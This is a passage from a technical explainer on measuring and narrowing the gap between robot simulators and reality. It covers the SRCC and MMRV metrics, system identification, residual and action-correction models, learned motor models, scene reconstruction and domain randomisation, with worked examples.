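The test shows what a policy relies on, but engineers still have to find out whether it will be available in the real world. A policy's reliance on its wrist camera does not show that the simulator is wrong, because a real robot may need the camera just as much.

The test also misses cases where a policy doesn't use a method that would work in reality because it didn't work in training. If an engineer gives the simulated mug a usable handle, a policy that has already learned to grasp the body will keep doing so, and its score won't change. The engineer would have to retrain the policy to discover that the handle works better.

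### Scores that are too good to be true

Developers can find some gaps without testing a real robot. If a simulated robot exceeds a physical limit that applies to every real robot, the simulator must be wrong.

Take a wheeled robot on a floor with $\mu = 0.5$. Friction limits its acceleration and braking to $\mu g$, or 4.9 m/s², however good its motors are. The quickest way to cover a distance $d$ from standstill to standstill is to accelerate for the first half and brake for the second, which takes

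$$t_{\min} = 2\sqrt{\frac{d}{\mu g}}.$$

The shortest possible time for the robot to travel 2 m is 1.28 seconds. In an engine with the four-sided friction pyramid, friction along the diagonal is 41% stronger, so the robot can cover the distance in 1.07 seconds. Any time below 1.28 seconds is therefore evidence of a simulator error. So are the routes recorded in Habitat that were shorter than the shortest possible route, and a simulated creature that gains more energy than its muscles supply.

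However, a clumsy policy could exploit the same friction and still take 1.4 seconds, which looks legitimate. Many tasks also have no useful limit to check against. Nobody knows the best possible way to fold a shirt, and a success rate of 100% is suspicious but not impossible. Human performance isn't a limit either. Aljalbout and colleagues cite drones that were trained in simulation and then beat human champions in real races.

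### Paired trials in a room and its replica

The most direct test is to run the same policies on the same trips in a real room and in its replica, as Kadian and colleagues did with LoCoBot. This catches errors nobody suspected, as long as they affect the tested policies in that room, but it requires a robot and many hours of supervision.

Engineers should compare individual attempts as well as totals. If a policy succeeds from 10 of 20 starting positions both in simulation and in the real world, the success rates match. But if the 10 positions that succeed in simulation are the 10 that fail in the real world, the simulator is wrong about every attempt.

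Tests for a gap often use too few trials. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a navigation policy through several real rooms and a replica of them made with *WorldComposer*, which turns panoramic photographs of rooms into simulated scenes. The policy found its target in 12 of 20 simulated attempts and 10 of 20 real ones. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates (simulated minus real) runs from about −21 to +41 percentage points, so these results don't rule out a large gap.

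### Measuring whether the simulator picks the right policy

With paired results for several policies, engineers can measure predictivity, which is how well simulated scores forecast real scores or the ranking of policies. The usual measure is the sim-vs-real correlation coefficient, or SRCC. Let $S_i$ be the simulated score of policy $i$, $R_i$ its real score, and $\bar S$ and $\bar R$ the averages over all $N$ policies. Then

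$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

This is the Pearson correlation. A negative value means that policies with higher simulated scores tend to do worse in reality. Many papers also report the Spearman correlation, which is the same calculation applied to the policies' ranks.

Neither shows how much a ranking mistake would cost. Swapping two policies that really score 0.50 and 0.49 hardly matters, while swapping 0.50 and 0.10 could ruin a project. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes this into account. For each policy, it finds all the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, and takes the largest real difference in score among them. It then averages these differences over the policies:

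$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}\;|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The bracketed term is 1 if simulation and reality disagree about which of the two policies is better, and 0 otherwise. An MMRV of 0 means the simulator ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose engineers test four policies, with these results:

| Policy | Simulated score | Real score | Wrongly ranked against | Largest real difference |
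|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | B, C, D | 0.20 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.50 | A | 0.20 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.45 | A | 0.15 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.40 | A | 0.10 |

The average scores are 0.75 in simulation and 0.4125 in reality. Putting the differences from these averages into the SRCC formula gives

$$\text{SRCC} = \frac{-0.0125}{\sqrt{0.05}\,\sqrt{0.021875}} \approx -0.38,$$

and the MMRV is

$$\frac{0.20+0.20+0.15+0.10}{4} = 0.1625.$$

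An engineer who picked the policy with the best simulated score would deploy A, the worst of the four in reality.

Only policy A lowers the SRCC and raises the MMRV. Without it, the SRCC is exactly 1 and the MMRV is 0, even though B, C and D still score 0.2 to 0.3 less in reality than in simulation.

### Recent results

Kim and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.96 and a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between simulated and real scores for picking up objects. The real scores came from 752 picking trials in RoboArena, a shared programme of tests on real robots. The simulated robots worked in generated houses instead of replicas of the real test sites, so the trials were not paired. The scoring also differed, since RoboArena gives credit for partial success, while a simulated pick counts only if the robot lifts the object at least 1 cm.

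The researchers didn't copy the rooms in which they checked their predictions, which makes the result more impressive in one respect but would also make a disagreement between the scores hard to trace to a cause. The 752 real trials make the real scores more precise, but they don't add points to the correlation, which has only one per policy. For opening and closing things such as drawers, there were fewer real trials, and the correlations were positive but much less certain.

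Lu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between simulated and real results for a two-armed robot that set out tableware, opened a microwave and folded cloth. They tested four types of policy at four levels of difficulty, from familiar scenes and objects to unfamiliar ones. They averaged the results over the three tasks, which gave 16 points, one for each policy type and level. Each policy had 100 simulated and 20 real attempts per task and level.

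Pooling like this can inflate a correlation. If one level is easy and another hard in both simulation and reality, the scores will rise together even if the simulator ranks the policies at random within each level. Here, the correlation also holds within each level. Calculated from the published scores, it is 0.92 across the four policies at the easiest level and about 0.99 at each of the others. *H2RBench* (2026) also pools 16 combinations of method and task, but reports MMRV for the ranking within tasks to guard against this problem.

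But Lu and colleagues apparently trained the simulated and real versions of each policy separately, using 100 scripted demonstrations per task for the simulated version and 50 human ones for the real version. If so, the result shows that the simulator can be used to predict which type of policy will learn best, but not that a particular trained network will do as well on the robot as in simulation.

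### Three benchmarks, three rankings

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares several simulators instead of validating one. A VLA (vision-language-action) model is a network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The researchers tested five of these models on nine tabletop tasks, in three simulated benchmarks and on a real robot arm. They varied the scene's appearance and layout, the wording of the instruction, and the objects to be handled. In total, they ran 11,800 simulated attempts and 1,115 real ones.

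| Benchmark | Engine | Spearman | Pearson | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | Isaac Sim | 0.700 | 0.785 | 0.030 |
| VLA-Arena | MuJoCo | 0.575 | 0.725 | 0.060 |
| SIMPLER | SAPIEN | 0.400 | 0.402 | 0.128 |

These averages hide large differences, and a benchmark can be reliable for one kind of change but useless for another. VLA-Arena ranked all five models correctly when the wording changed. When the appearance changed, its Spearman correlation was zero, and the model it ranked second came last on the real robot.

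The researchers also checked whether models fail for the same reasons in each simulated benchmark as on the real robot. For each model, they scored the least harmful change as 0, the most harmful as 1, and the others in proportion. If a model succeeds 60% of the time with a new appearance, 50% with new wording, 40% with a new layout and 20% with new objects, the scores are 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. On the real robot, new objects did the most harm, followed by layout, wording and appearance. The order was the same in REALM, but in VLA-Arena layout did the most harm, and SIMPLER had no test with new objects. The benchmarks that matched the real failures better also ranked the models better, but there were only three benchmarks.

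The researchers tested whether mismatched objects, rather than unrealistic simulation, explained the poor rankings. In REALM, they replaced a banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot and a cucumber, and briefly retrained the models for each. The success rates changed but the ranking didn't. They conclude that the simulator's overall realism matters more than the choice of object. The test suggests that the object is an unlikely cause, at least for this one task, but it doesn't show which part of the simulator is responsible.

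One method is to train each model briefly in the simulator before testing it there. A model that has learned mostly from real images may do badly in simulation only because the graphics differ from those images, and brief training removes this disadvantage. In REALM, it raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.700 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with none, which the researchers attribute to overfitting to the simulator.

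### What a high correlation can hide

Most of these correlations come from a handful of policies. With only five, a correlation of 0.785 has a 95% interval from about −0.32 to 0.98. The real scores are uncertain too. The VLA comparison used five real attempts per task, or about 45 for each score, so a model with a true success rate of 50% could easily score 43% or 57%. More trials reduce this second uncertainty, and Jeon and Ye found that the correlation for their world model rose as they ran more. But more trials don't make up for having few policies, and their comparison used eight.

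When testing how well simulation scores predict real ones, the choice of policies matters as much as the number of policies. Suppose four good policies score 0.80, 0.84, 0.82 and 0.86 in simulation, and 0.86, 0.80, 0.84 and 0.82 in reality. The correlation is −0.8, so the simulator tends to rank the better policies lower. Adding one broken policy that scores 0.10 in both places raises the correlation to 0.99. Researchers who include a few weak or half-trained policies can therefore report a high correlation for a simulator that can't tell which of the good policies is best.

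A high correlation can also result from choosing simulator settings that fit one laboratory. Kadian and colleagues propose tuning simulators to improve SRCC, and they chose their own best settings using trials in a single lab. The choice of ten practice demonstrations in REALM has the same weakness, because the researchers made it by comparison with the same real results they then reported. A fairer test would choose the settings using some rooms and policies and report the correlation for others.

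Correlation also doesn't measure the absolute gap, as policies B, C and D showed. *DREAM* (2026) tests policies in a reconstruction of the robot's workspace. The correlations for two tasks are 0.98 and 0.99 and the MMRV is zero, yet no policy scored higher in simulation than in reality, so the reconstruction seems consistently too hard. It can still be used to choose the best of the paper's three types of policy, but the gap matters if a customer wants to know whether the robot will succeed 95% of the time.

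The simplest measure of the absolute gap is the mean bias error, which *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) uses for a simulator of surgical robots:

$$\text{MBE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(S_i-R_i).$$

Errors in opposite directions cancel out, however. Averaged over all policies and levels of difficulty, the success rates in Lu and colleagues' tests were:

| Task | Simulation | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Fold cloth | 46.6% | 27.5% |
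| Open microwave | 58.5% | 71.3% |
| Set tableware | 56.4% | 58.4% |
| All three | 53.8% | 52.4% |

The simulator's overall bias was just over one percentage point, but it overestimated success at cloth folding by 19 points and underestimated success at the microwave task by 13. Some individual results were further off. With unfamiliar scenes and objects, one policy folded cloth in 38% of simulated attempts and 5% of real ones.

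The hardest problem, which also affects world models, is that a simulator that ranks existing policies well can still mislead engineers who train new ones in it. Suppose engineers validate a simulator using B, C and D, which learned from human demonstrations. The SRCC is 1, so the engineers trust the simulator and train A in it by reinforcement learning. A learns to exploit a quirk that the other policies never encountered, and scores 0.90 in simulation but 0.30 on the robot, even though the simulator hasn't changed since it was validated.

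The recent results mostly concern policies like B, C and D. The π models that Kim and colleagues tested, for example, had learned mainly from real robots. The researchers plan to support reinforcement learning in their scenes, but their correlation of 0.96 doesn't measure how well the simulator would predict the performance of policies trained that way. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) tests simulated objects with a fixed probe so that the results don't depend on how well a policy was trained. This is a sensible way to check the model of a hinge, but it doesn't test whether a policy could learn to exploit that model.

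Engineers therefore have to repeat the tests as training goes on. One precaution that takes few resources is to run each saved version of the policy in a second simulator that isn't used for training. If the policy's score keeps rising in the first simulator but starts to fall in the second, the policy may have begun to exploit a quirk of the first. Real trials are most useful for the policies with the highest simulated scores, because choosing policies by score makes those scores the most likely to be inflated.

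## How is a simulator brought closer to reality?

Replaying a robot's recorded actions in a simulator shows how far the simulator drifts from reality, and the same recording can help engineers reduce the drift. If one of the simulator's parameters is wrong, they can estimate a better value. If the simulator follows a wrong rule or leaves out a real effect, they can train a neural network to correct the resulting error.

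### Fitting a number

Suppose an engineer launches a block across a floor at 2 m/s and it stops after 0.51 m. If only friction slows it down, the stopping-distance formula from the braking example, $d = v^2/(2\mu g)$, gives

$$\mu = \frac{v^2}{2gd} = \frac{2^2}{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.51} \approx 0.40.$$

This is system identification in its simplest form. A whole robot has no formula that engineers can turn around in this way, so a program replays the recording with many different sets of parameters $\phi$ and keeps the set that comes closest:

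$$\phi^* = \arg\min_{\phi} \sum_{t} \big\| s_t^{\text{sim}}(\phi) - s_t^{\text{real}} \big\|^2.$$

*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) fitted 50 numbers like this for a humanoid robot with 23 joints. Four described the mass and balance of its torso, and the rest described how strongly each joint's controller reacts to errors. Aljalbout and colleagues note that engineers also commonly fit delays and control frequencies.

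The data must depend on the parameter that engineers want to find. The block's mass doesn't appear in the formula for $d$, because a heavier block has more friction but is also harder to slow down. Engineers therefore can't work out the mass from recordings of sliding blocks, however many or accurate they are. They have to push the block with a known force. If $\mu$ is 0.4 and a push of 10 N accelerates the block at 1.08 m/s², its mass is $10/(1.08 + 0.4 \times 9.81)$, or 2 kg.

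Suppose the friction coefficient is really 0.375 while the block moves faster than 1 m/s and 0.5 when it moves more slowly. A block launched at 2 m/s still slides 51 cm, so the first experiment gives the same result. But a block launched at 1 m/s slides 10.2 cm, where a simulator with $\mu = 0.4$ predicts 12.7 cm. Setting $\mu$ to 0.5 corrects the short slide but reduces the predicted long slide to 41 cm. The value that minimises the total squared error is about 0.405, which is off by 0.6 cm on the long slide and 2.4 cm on the short one.

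No single friction coefficient fits both launches, because the error is structural. The engineer could add a second coefficient, but only after working out that friction depends on speed. Data from only one launch speed would have given no sign of this.

### Correcting the simulator's prediction

A residual model avoids having to guess the missing rule. The simulator makes its usual prediction, $f_{\text{sim}}$, and a learned term $r_\theta$ adjusts it:

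$$\hat s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}(s_t, a_t) + r_\theta(s_t, a_t).$$

To train $r_\theta$, engineers need real recordings of the state, the action and the next state. They set the simulator to each recorded state, apply the recorded action, and teach the network to predict what is left over:

$$r_\theta(s_t, a_t) \approx s_{t+1}^{\text{real}} - f_{\text{sim}}(s_t^{\text{real}}, a_t^{\text{real}}).$$

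With $\mu = 0.4$ and a time step of 10 ms, the simulated block loses 3.9 cm/s at every step. The real block loses 3.7 cm/s when it is moving faster than 1 m/s and 4.9 cm/s when it is moving slower. Without any input identifying friction as the cause, the network can learn to add about 0.2 cm/s to the simulated block's speed at each step above 1 m/s and subtract another 1 cm/s below it.

The recordings have to include every part of the state that matters, which can require outside cameras as well as the robot's own sensors. The correction can also break rules that the simulator enforced, for instance by moving a foot slightly into the floor.

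Residual models have worked well for drones. A drone in flight touches nothing, and much of its simulator's error comes from airflow around the propellers and body, which is hard to calculate but varies fairly smoothly with speed. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) combined training in simulation with residuals learned from real flights. The resulting drone, Swift, estimated its speed and position from onboard sensors alone. It raced three human champions, two of them world champions of international leagues, and won several races. These wins are strong evidence that the whole system worked, but not of how much the residuals contributed.

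### Changing the command instead

Engineers can also alter the commands sent to the simulator instead of its physics. Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, did this for the NAO, a small humanoid used in robot football competitions. One of their simulators, SimSpark, moved each joint to its commanded angle almost instantly, while the real joints lagged.

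Their method uses two learned models. The forward model, $f_{\text{real}}$, predicts what the real robot would do after an action. The inverse model, $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$, works out which action would produce that same result in the simulator. Together they replace the policy's action $a_t$ with

$$\hat a_t = f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s_t,\; f_{\text{real}}(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

Suppose the policy commands a knee to bend by 10 degrees, but the real knee would bend only 6 degrees before the next command. The forward model predicts the 6-degree bend, the inverse model calculates that the simulated knee needs a 6-degree command to match it, and the simulator receives that command. The policy therefore learns that a 10-degree command produces a 6-degree bend. Because both models make errors, Hanna and Stone blended the new command with the original one to keep the simulated walk stable.

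The forward model trains on recordings from the real robot, while the inverse model trains on simulated data, which is much easier to collect. Hanna and Stone recorded 15 real walks, about five minutes in total. An algorithm then adjusted the 15 parameters of an existing hand-designed walk over 30,000 simulated attempts. The researchers tried the ten most promising versions on the robot, five times each. The NAO's speed rose from 19.5 to 26.3 cm/s, and a second round of recording and training raised it to 28.0 cm/s.

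That is a gain of 43%, but the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement because the researchers ran the original walk at 75% of its maximum setting, the fastest they had found reliably stable. At the full setting, the original walk averaged 24.3 cm/s over five stable runs, and the learned walk was 15% faster than that. The researchers also don't report how a walk trained in the uncorrected simulator performed on the real robot.

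They did make that comparison using Gazebo, a more detailed simulator, in place of reality. In seven of ten trials, training in plain SimSpark found no stable improvement. Adding random noise to the actions, as Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had done, reduced the failures to five, and the action transformation reduced them to one.

The method assumes that some simulated action can reproduce whatever the real robot did. This is plausible for a lagging joint, since the simulator can always apply less force. Hanna and Stone expect the assumption to fail when outside forces resist the robot. For example, if the simulator represents a mug by its convex hull, the opening in the handle is filled in, and no command can put a finger through it.

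Using two learned models in a row also causes problems, because the second receives the first one's mistakes. Karnan, Desai and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* by applying the two-model method to two identical simulators. The actions should have stayed the same, but the method changed them noticeably. It still worked for a policy with a tiny network, but often failed for policies with larger networks.

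Karnan and colleagues replaced the pair with one network that learns how much to change each action. It trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward for making the simulator's next state match the prediction of a model of the real robot. In one test, the "real" robot was a simulated hopping robot with a torso 27% heavier than the original's. After three rounds of correction, the policy trained with the new method performed as well as one trained directly on the heavier robot, while the earlier method barely helped. All of their tests used a modified simulator in place of a real robot.

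### Recording what the motors really do

Sometimes engineers know which part of the simulator is at fault and can replace just that part. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues replaced the simulated motors of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They trusted their equations for its rigid legs and for contact with the ground, which used the full round friction cone. But each joint has a motor, gears, a spring and its own control software, and nobody had a good model of how these work together.

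The researchers made the robot's feet trace waves of different sizes, at 1 to 25 cycles per second, while the feet kept touching and leaving the ground and people occasionally shoved the robot. They recorded 400 samples per second from each of its 12 identical joints, which gave over a million samples in under four minutes. They then trained a small network to predict the torque at a joint from its speed and its position error, which is the difference between where the policy told the joint to be and where it is. The network used the current values of both and their values at two moments in the previous 20 ms.

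The network's typical error was 0.74 newton metres (Nm) on recordings not used in training, compared with 3.55 Nm for a model that assumes an ideal motor that delivers any commanded torque immediately. The joints can produce up to 40 Nm.

Hwangbo and colleagues then trained walking policies in the same way with three different motor models. With the policy trained on the ideal motor, the real robot fell before completing a step. It also fell with the policy trained on a conventional model, which the researchers had built from the motor's actual control code and measured properties and tuned for more than a week. With the policy trained on the learned model, it walked for five minutes without a failure. A separate policy trained for speed reached 1.5 m/s, beating the robot's previous record of 1.2 m/s, and another got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions tested.

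Changing only the motor model took the robot from falling over to walking, which is unusually clear evidence that the correction helped. The researchers also randomised the robot's masses and joint positions in training, but that alone wasn't enough to make the policies trained with the other motor models work.

The method depends on measuring torque, which ANYmal's joints do well. Gao and colleagues point out that many widely used robots can't do this.

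### A humanoid that wore out its motors

Gao and colleagues wanted the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 m tall, to copy athletic human movements such as kicks, jumps and basketball players' celebrations. Policies trained in simulation could follow these movements on the real robot, but not closely.

Their correction, like that of Karnan and colleagues, is a network $\pi^{\Delta}$ that changes the action before the simulator receives it:

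$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \pi^{\Delta}(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

One method trains a network to adjust the simulated robot's actions so that its motion matches recordings of the real robot. In training, the simulated robot starts in a recorded real state and applies the recorded action plus the network's change. The reward is higher the closer the simulated robot comes to the next recorded state, and lower for large changes. The network is then frozen, the original policy continues training in the corrected simulator, and the resulting policy runs on the real robot without the correction. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to weaken the commands, and the policy learns to jump with less motor force.

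The researchers first compared methods by training in one simulator, Isaac Gym, and treating another, Genesis, as the real world. The table shows the average error in body position, in millimetres. The middle column shows the error when replaying one second of recorded actions. The last column shows the error when policies attempted the hardest movements in Genesis after further training in each corrected simulator.

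| Correction | Replay error | Error after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5 | 175 |
| System identification | 76.5 | 186 |
| Residual model | 50.2 | 190 |
| Changed actions | 36.9 | 129 |

Fitting 50 parameters hardly reduced the replay error, which suggests that the two simulators differ in their rules as well as their parameter values. The residual model reduced the error by 39%, but policies trained with it did no better than policies trained without correction. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. A correction that matches recorded movements well can still be wrong for the different movements a policy makes during training.

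The researchers also tested whether their method helped only by making the policy less sensitive to how its motors behave. Random changes to the actions reduced the error in Genesis to 150 mm according to the paper's text, or 173 mm according to a caption. The learned changes reduced it to 126 mm.

In simulation, correcting all 23 joints had taken more than 400 recorded movements. On real robots, the athletic movements overheated the motors, and two robots broke during data collection. The researchers therefore settled for 100 recordings and corrected only the ankles, whose mechanical linkage is difficult to simulate.

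With this smaller correction, the average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm during a kick and from 159 to 112 mm during a celebration. The second result is more encouraging because the celebration was not in the correction's training data. But these are only two movements, and the only comparison on the real robot was with the uncorrected policy, so the results don't show whether system identification would have done as well with the same recordings.

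### Building the simulator from a scan

The methods above require an existing simulation of the robot's surroundings. Real-to-sim reconstruction builds one from photographs, video or 3D scans, as Kadian and colleagues did for their lab. Aljalbout and colleagues divide the work into recovering what shape things are, how they move, and how they look from any angle.

Cameras record the appearance and shape of visible surfaces well, but much of what a robot needs to know is not visible. A full milk carton looks the same as an empty one, though it may weigh thirty times as much. A polished floor and a freshly waxed one can look alike but have different friction. If nobody opens a cupboard during the scan, the video may not show which side the hinges are on, or even that the door opens. Aljalbout and colleagues report that recent networks trained on large datasets can guess at such joints from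 images, but that a considerable gap remains.

A robot can learn by touch some of what cameras miss. *Fifty Failures a Day*, an investor's essay about robotics, describes a University of Washington system called ASID, in which a robot nudges an unfamiliar object, watches how it moves, and estimates its weight and friction from that motion before planning what to do. This is a form of system identification in which the robot chooses its own experiment. It works only for objects that the robot can safely push, and it has to be repeated if the object's properties change, as when a milk carton is emptied.

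*Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) makes the most ambitious recent claims. It was published by World Labs, which makes world models and had just acquired SceniX, a robot simulation firm. World Labs says that its system turns a real task into an accurate simulation, and that policies trained there with "zero real-world training data" work on real robots. In five of its demonstrations, including routing cables and moving test tubes, the robots ran for an hour without human help.

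"Zero" here refers to the policy's training. World Labs uses a good deal of real data earlier, when it captures the robot, its sensors, the objects and demonstrations of the task to build each simulation. The company acknowledges that shape, weight and friction may be uncertain, and says it chooses modelling techniques according to what matters for each task. It checks the simulation by replaying the same actions there and in the real world.

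An hour without intervention is impressive for handling cables, but it is a short test of reliability. If each attempt took 30 seconds, the robot made 120 of them. Even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.5%. *Fifty Failures a Day* says warehouses want robots that succeed 99.9% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 attempts without a failure, or 25 hours.

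World Labs also says that its simulator ranks policies correctly, based on 2,000 simulated and 100 real attempts for each saved version. This evidence comes from one task, in which a two-armed robot passes a cube between its hands, and a rigid cube is far easier to simulate than a cable.

Other 2026 results for training without real data are more mixed. NVIDIA's *SimFoundry* automatically generates simulated scenes and variations on them. NVIDIA compared policies trained on simulated data, on a small amount of real data, and on both. The table gives their success rates on a real robot, in percent.

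| Task | Simulated data | Real data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack dishware | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Store a marker | 24 | 60 | 92 |
| Put away rubbish | 20 | 56 | 92 |

A small amount of real data gave better results than simulated data alone on every task, and combining the two gave much better results than either on the two harder tasks. These are also a developer's own figures. They suggest that generated scenes are more dependable as a supplement to real demonstrations than as a replacement for them.

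*Scaling Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Robot VLAs with Generative 3D Worlds* (2026) reports that further training in generated scenes raised a robot's success rate in the real world by 53.3 percentage points, to 75%, in 240 trials across 12 scenes. More varied scenes gave better results, so the finding supports making simulated scenes varied at least as much as making them accurate. The paper doesn't test whether a scan of a particular room captures the friction of its floor.

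### Why teams repeat the cycle

A learned correction is reliable only near the data it was trained on. If the engineer with the sliding block recorded launches of up to 2 m/s, the residual network has no training data for launches at 3 m/s. It will still output a correction at that speed, but using it may be worse than using no correction.

Training is meant to change how the robot moves, so errors in the correction that don't show up in the recorded movements are likely to matter. For example, engineers might record a slow walk, use it to correct the simulator, and then train a faster walk there. The faster walk swings the legs harder and lands at different angles, so it depends on parts of the correction that weren't tested with the slow walk. If those parts make movement easier than it is in reality, training will favour movements that exploit the error.

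Hanna and Stone saw signs of this in their simulated comparison. They ran ten rounds of policy updates on each corrected simulator, but the best walk typically appeared in the second or third round. After that, the policies increasingly fitted a simulator that was no longer accurate for them. The remedy is to record the new walk, correct the simulator again and continue training, as they did for the NAO's second improvement. The last step in Aljalbout and colleagues' general recipe for transfer is also to adjust the simulator and retrain.

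Engineers may need fewer rounds if they collect broader data at the start. Hwangbo and colleagues shook ANYmal's legs across a wide range of speeds instead of recording its normal walk, because networks trained on a narrower range produced unnatural vibrations. When they later tested the motor model on recordings of their trained policies, its error rose from 0.74 to 0.97 Nm, while the ideal motor's error rose to 5.74 Nm. The correction was still accurate enough, and the policies kept working for more than three months, even after the researchers fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

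Repeating the cycle doesn't help with behaviour that the policy avoids, like grasping the mug by its handle, because no new recording will show it.

Each round also requires more real runs, and the gains tend to shrink. The NAO's first round added 6.8 cm/s to its speed, and the second added 1.7 cm/s. Another fifteen walks are easy to do with a small robot on a carpet, but if a humanoid breaks while practising jumps, its hardware may fail before the simulator is accurate.

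## How are policies trained to work despite a wrong simulator?

Engineers can train a policy to tolerate some of a simulator's errors instead of correcting them all. Many methods for doing this build on Jakobi's idea of randomising the simulator.

### The average case and the worst case

In domain randomisation, a program draws new simulator parameters $\xi$, such as masses, friction coefficients and delays, at the start of each attempt and keeps them fixed until the attempt ends. Training then looks for the policy with the highest average return:

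$$\pi_{\text{avg}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big].$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of parameters. Engineers usually choose it by setting a range for each parameter. They hope the real world will behave like one more draw from $P$, as *Injection Optimization at Particle Accelerators via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. If it does, the policy needs no further training on the real machine, which is called zero-shot transfer.

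A more cautious objective considers only the simulator in which the policy does worst:

$$\pi_{\text{worst}} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\xi}\; J_{\xi}(\pi).$$

Suppose a robot drives towards a shelf at 1 m/s. In nine out of ten simulators the friction coefficient $\mu$ is 0.5 and the robot needs 10.2 cm to stop, but in the tenth $\mu$ is 0.3 and it needs 17.0 cm. It scores 1 for stopping within 2 cm of the shelf, 0.7 for stopping farther away and having to creep forward, and 0 for hitting it. A policy that starts braking 11 cm from the shelf averages 0.9 but crashes in the tenth simulator. One that starts braking at 18 cm averages 0.73 and never scores below 0.7. Maximising the average score therefore selects the first policy, while maximising the worst-case score selects the second.

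Adversarial training approximates the worst case by training a second network to disrupt the robot's policy. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a version by Pinto and others in which this adversary learns to push the robot off balance while the policy learns to resist. Engineers have to limit the adversary's strength, because if it can push arbitrarily hard, every policy fails and the robot can't learn.

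A policy trained without randomisation can do well in simulation and still fail on the real robot. In *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026), a policy trained and tested in a fixed simulator stayed upright about as reliably as policies trained and tested in randomised simulators. On the real bicycle, policies trained in the fixed simulator made it vibrate strongly and fall immediately.

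### Widening the ranges automatically

Choosing the ranges manually is slow because engineers have to keep testing their choices on the robot. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) automated the choice for OpenAI's five-fingered robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, and the policy had to turn them without dropping the cube.

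Training began in a single simulator with parameters calibrated to the real hand. The algorithm then repeatedly picked one parameter, fixed it at the edge of its current range, and drew the others at random from their ranges. For example, if the cube's friction ranged from 0.9 to 1.1, it might run attempts with friction at exactly 1.1. Once it had enough results, it compared the average number of successes with two thresholds. It widened the range at that edge if the average was above the upper threshold, and narrowed it if the average was below the lower one. The policy therefore faced harder variations only once it could handle the existing ones.

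The researchers trained the policy for several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, giving it about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The policy then solved a Rubik's cube with the real hand, which it had never used in training.

Akkaya and colleagues argue that training in varied simulators made the policy adaptive as well as tolerant. The network had a memory and was too small to store a separate solution for every simulator it was trained in, so they think it learned to identify how the current hand and cube behaved and adjust to them. They report signs of this in its internal state.

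This famous example of randomisation also relied on correcting structural errors in the simulation by hand. In the old simulation, the two outer joints of each finger moved by about the same amount, whereas in the real hand the inner of the two bends first. The researchers added simulated tendons and pulleys to reproduce this and recalibrated the hand, which improved performance significantly. They also added motor backlash and delays, which the physics engine didn't model.

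### Working out what the world is like

A policy that adapts can avoid choosing between crashing and creeping. If the robot approaching the shelf briefly taps its brakes, it can sense how slippery the floor is, then brake at 11 cm or 18 cm as needed. If the tap lowers its score by 0.02, the robot scores 0.98 on both floors.

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, built this ability into a policy for the A1, a four-legged robot. RMA stands for rapid motor adaptation. In simulation, the program knows the parameters $\xi$, so one network can compress them into a short list of numbers, $z$, and the walking policy can use that list to choose its actions:

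$$z = q(\xi), \qquad a_t = \pi(s_t, z).$$

The real robot has no access to $\xi$. A second network therefore learns to estimate $z$ from what the robot has recently sensed and done:

$$\hat z_t = h\big(s_{t-k},\, a_{t-k},\, \ldots,\, s_{t-1},\, a_{t-1}\big) \approx z.$$

If the legs push as usual but the body moves less than expected, the robot may be slipping or carrying a load. The second network doesn't have to identify the cause, as long as its estimate leads to a suitable step. Kumar and colleagues trained everything in simulation, and the real A1 walked over rocks, sand, tall vegetation and slippery ground without fine-tuning.

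A policy with memory can also learn to adapt without a separate network for estimating the conditions. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2017) found that policies with memory handled more variation in training than those without, and transferred better to a real robot. But a policy can't adapt to a condition until its effects reach the robot's sensors, so a robot standing still on ice can't adjust to the slippery floor.

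Engineers can also use parameters available only in simulation, called privileged information, to train a teacher policy. The teacher learns quickly because it doesn't have to infer anything from noisy sensors. A student policy that receives only the real robot's sensor readings then learns to reproduce the teacher's actions.

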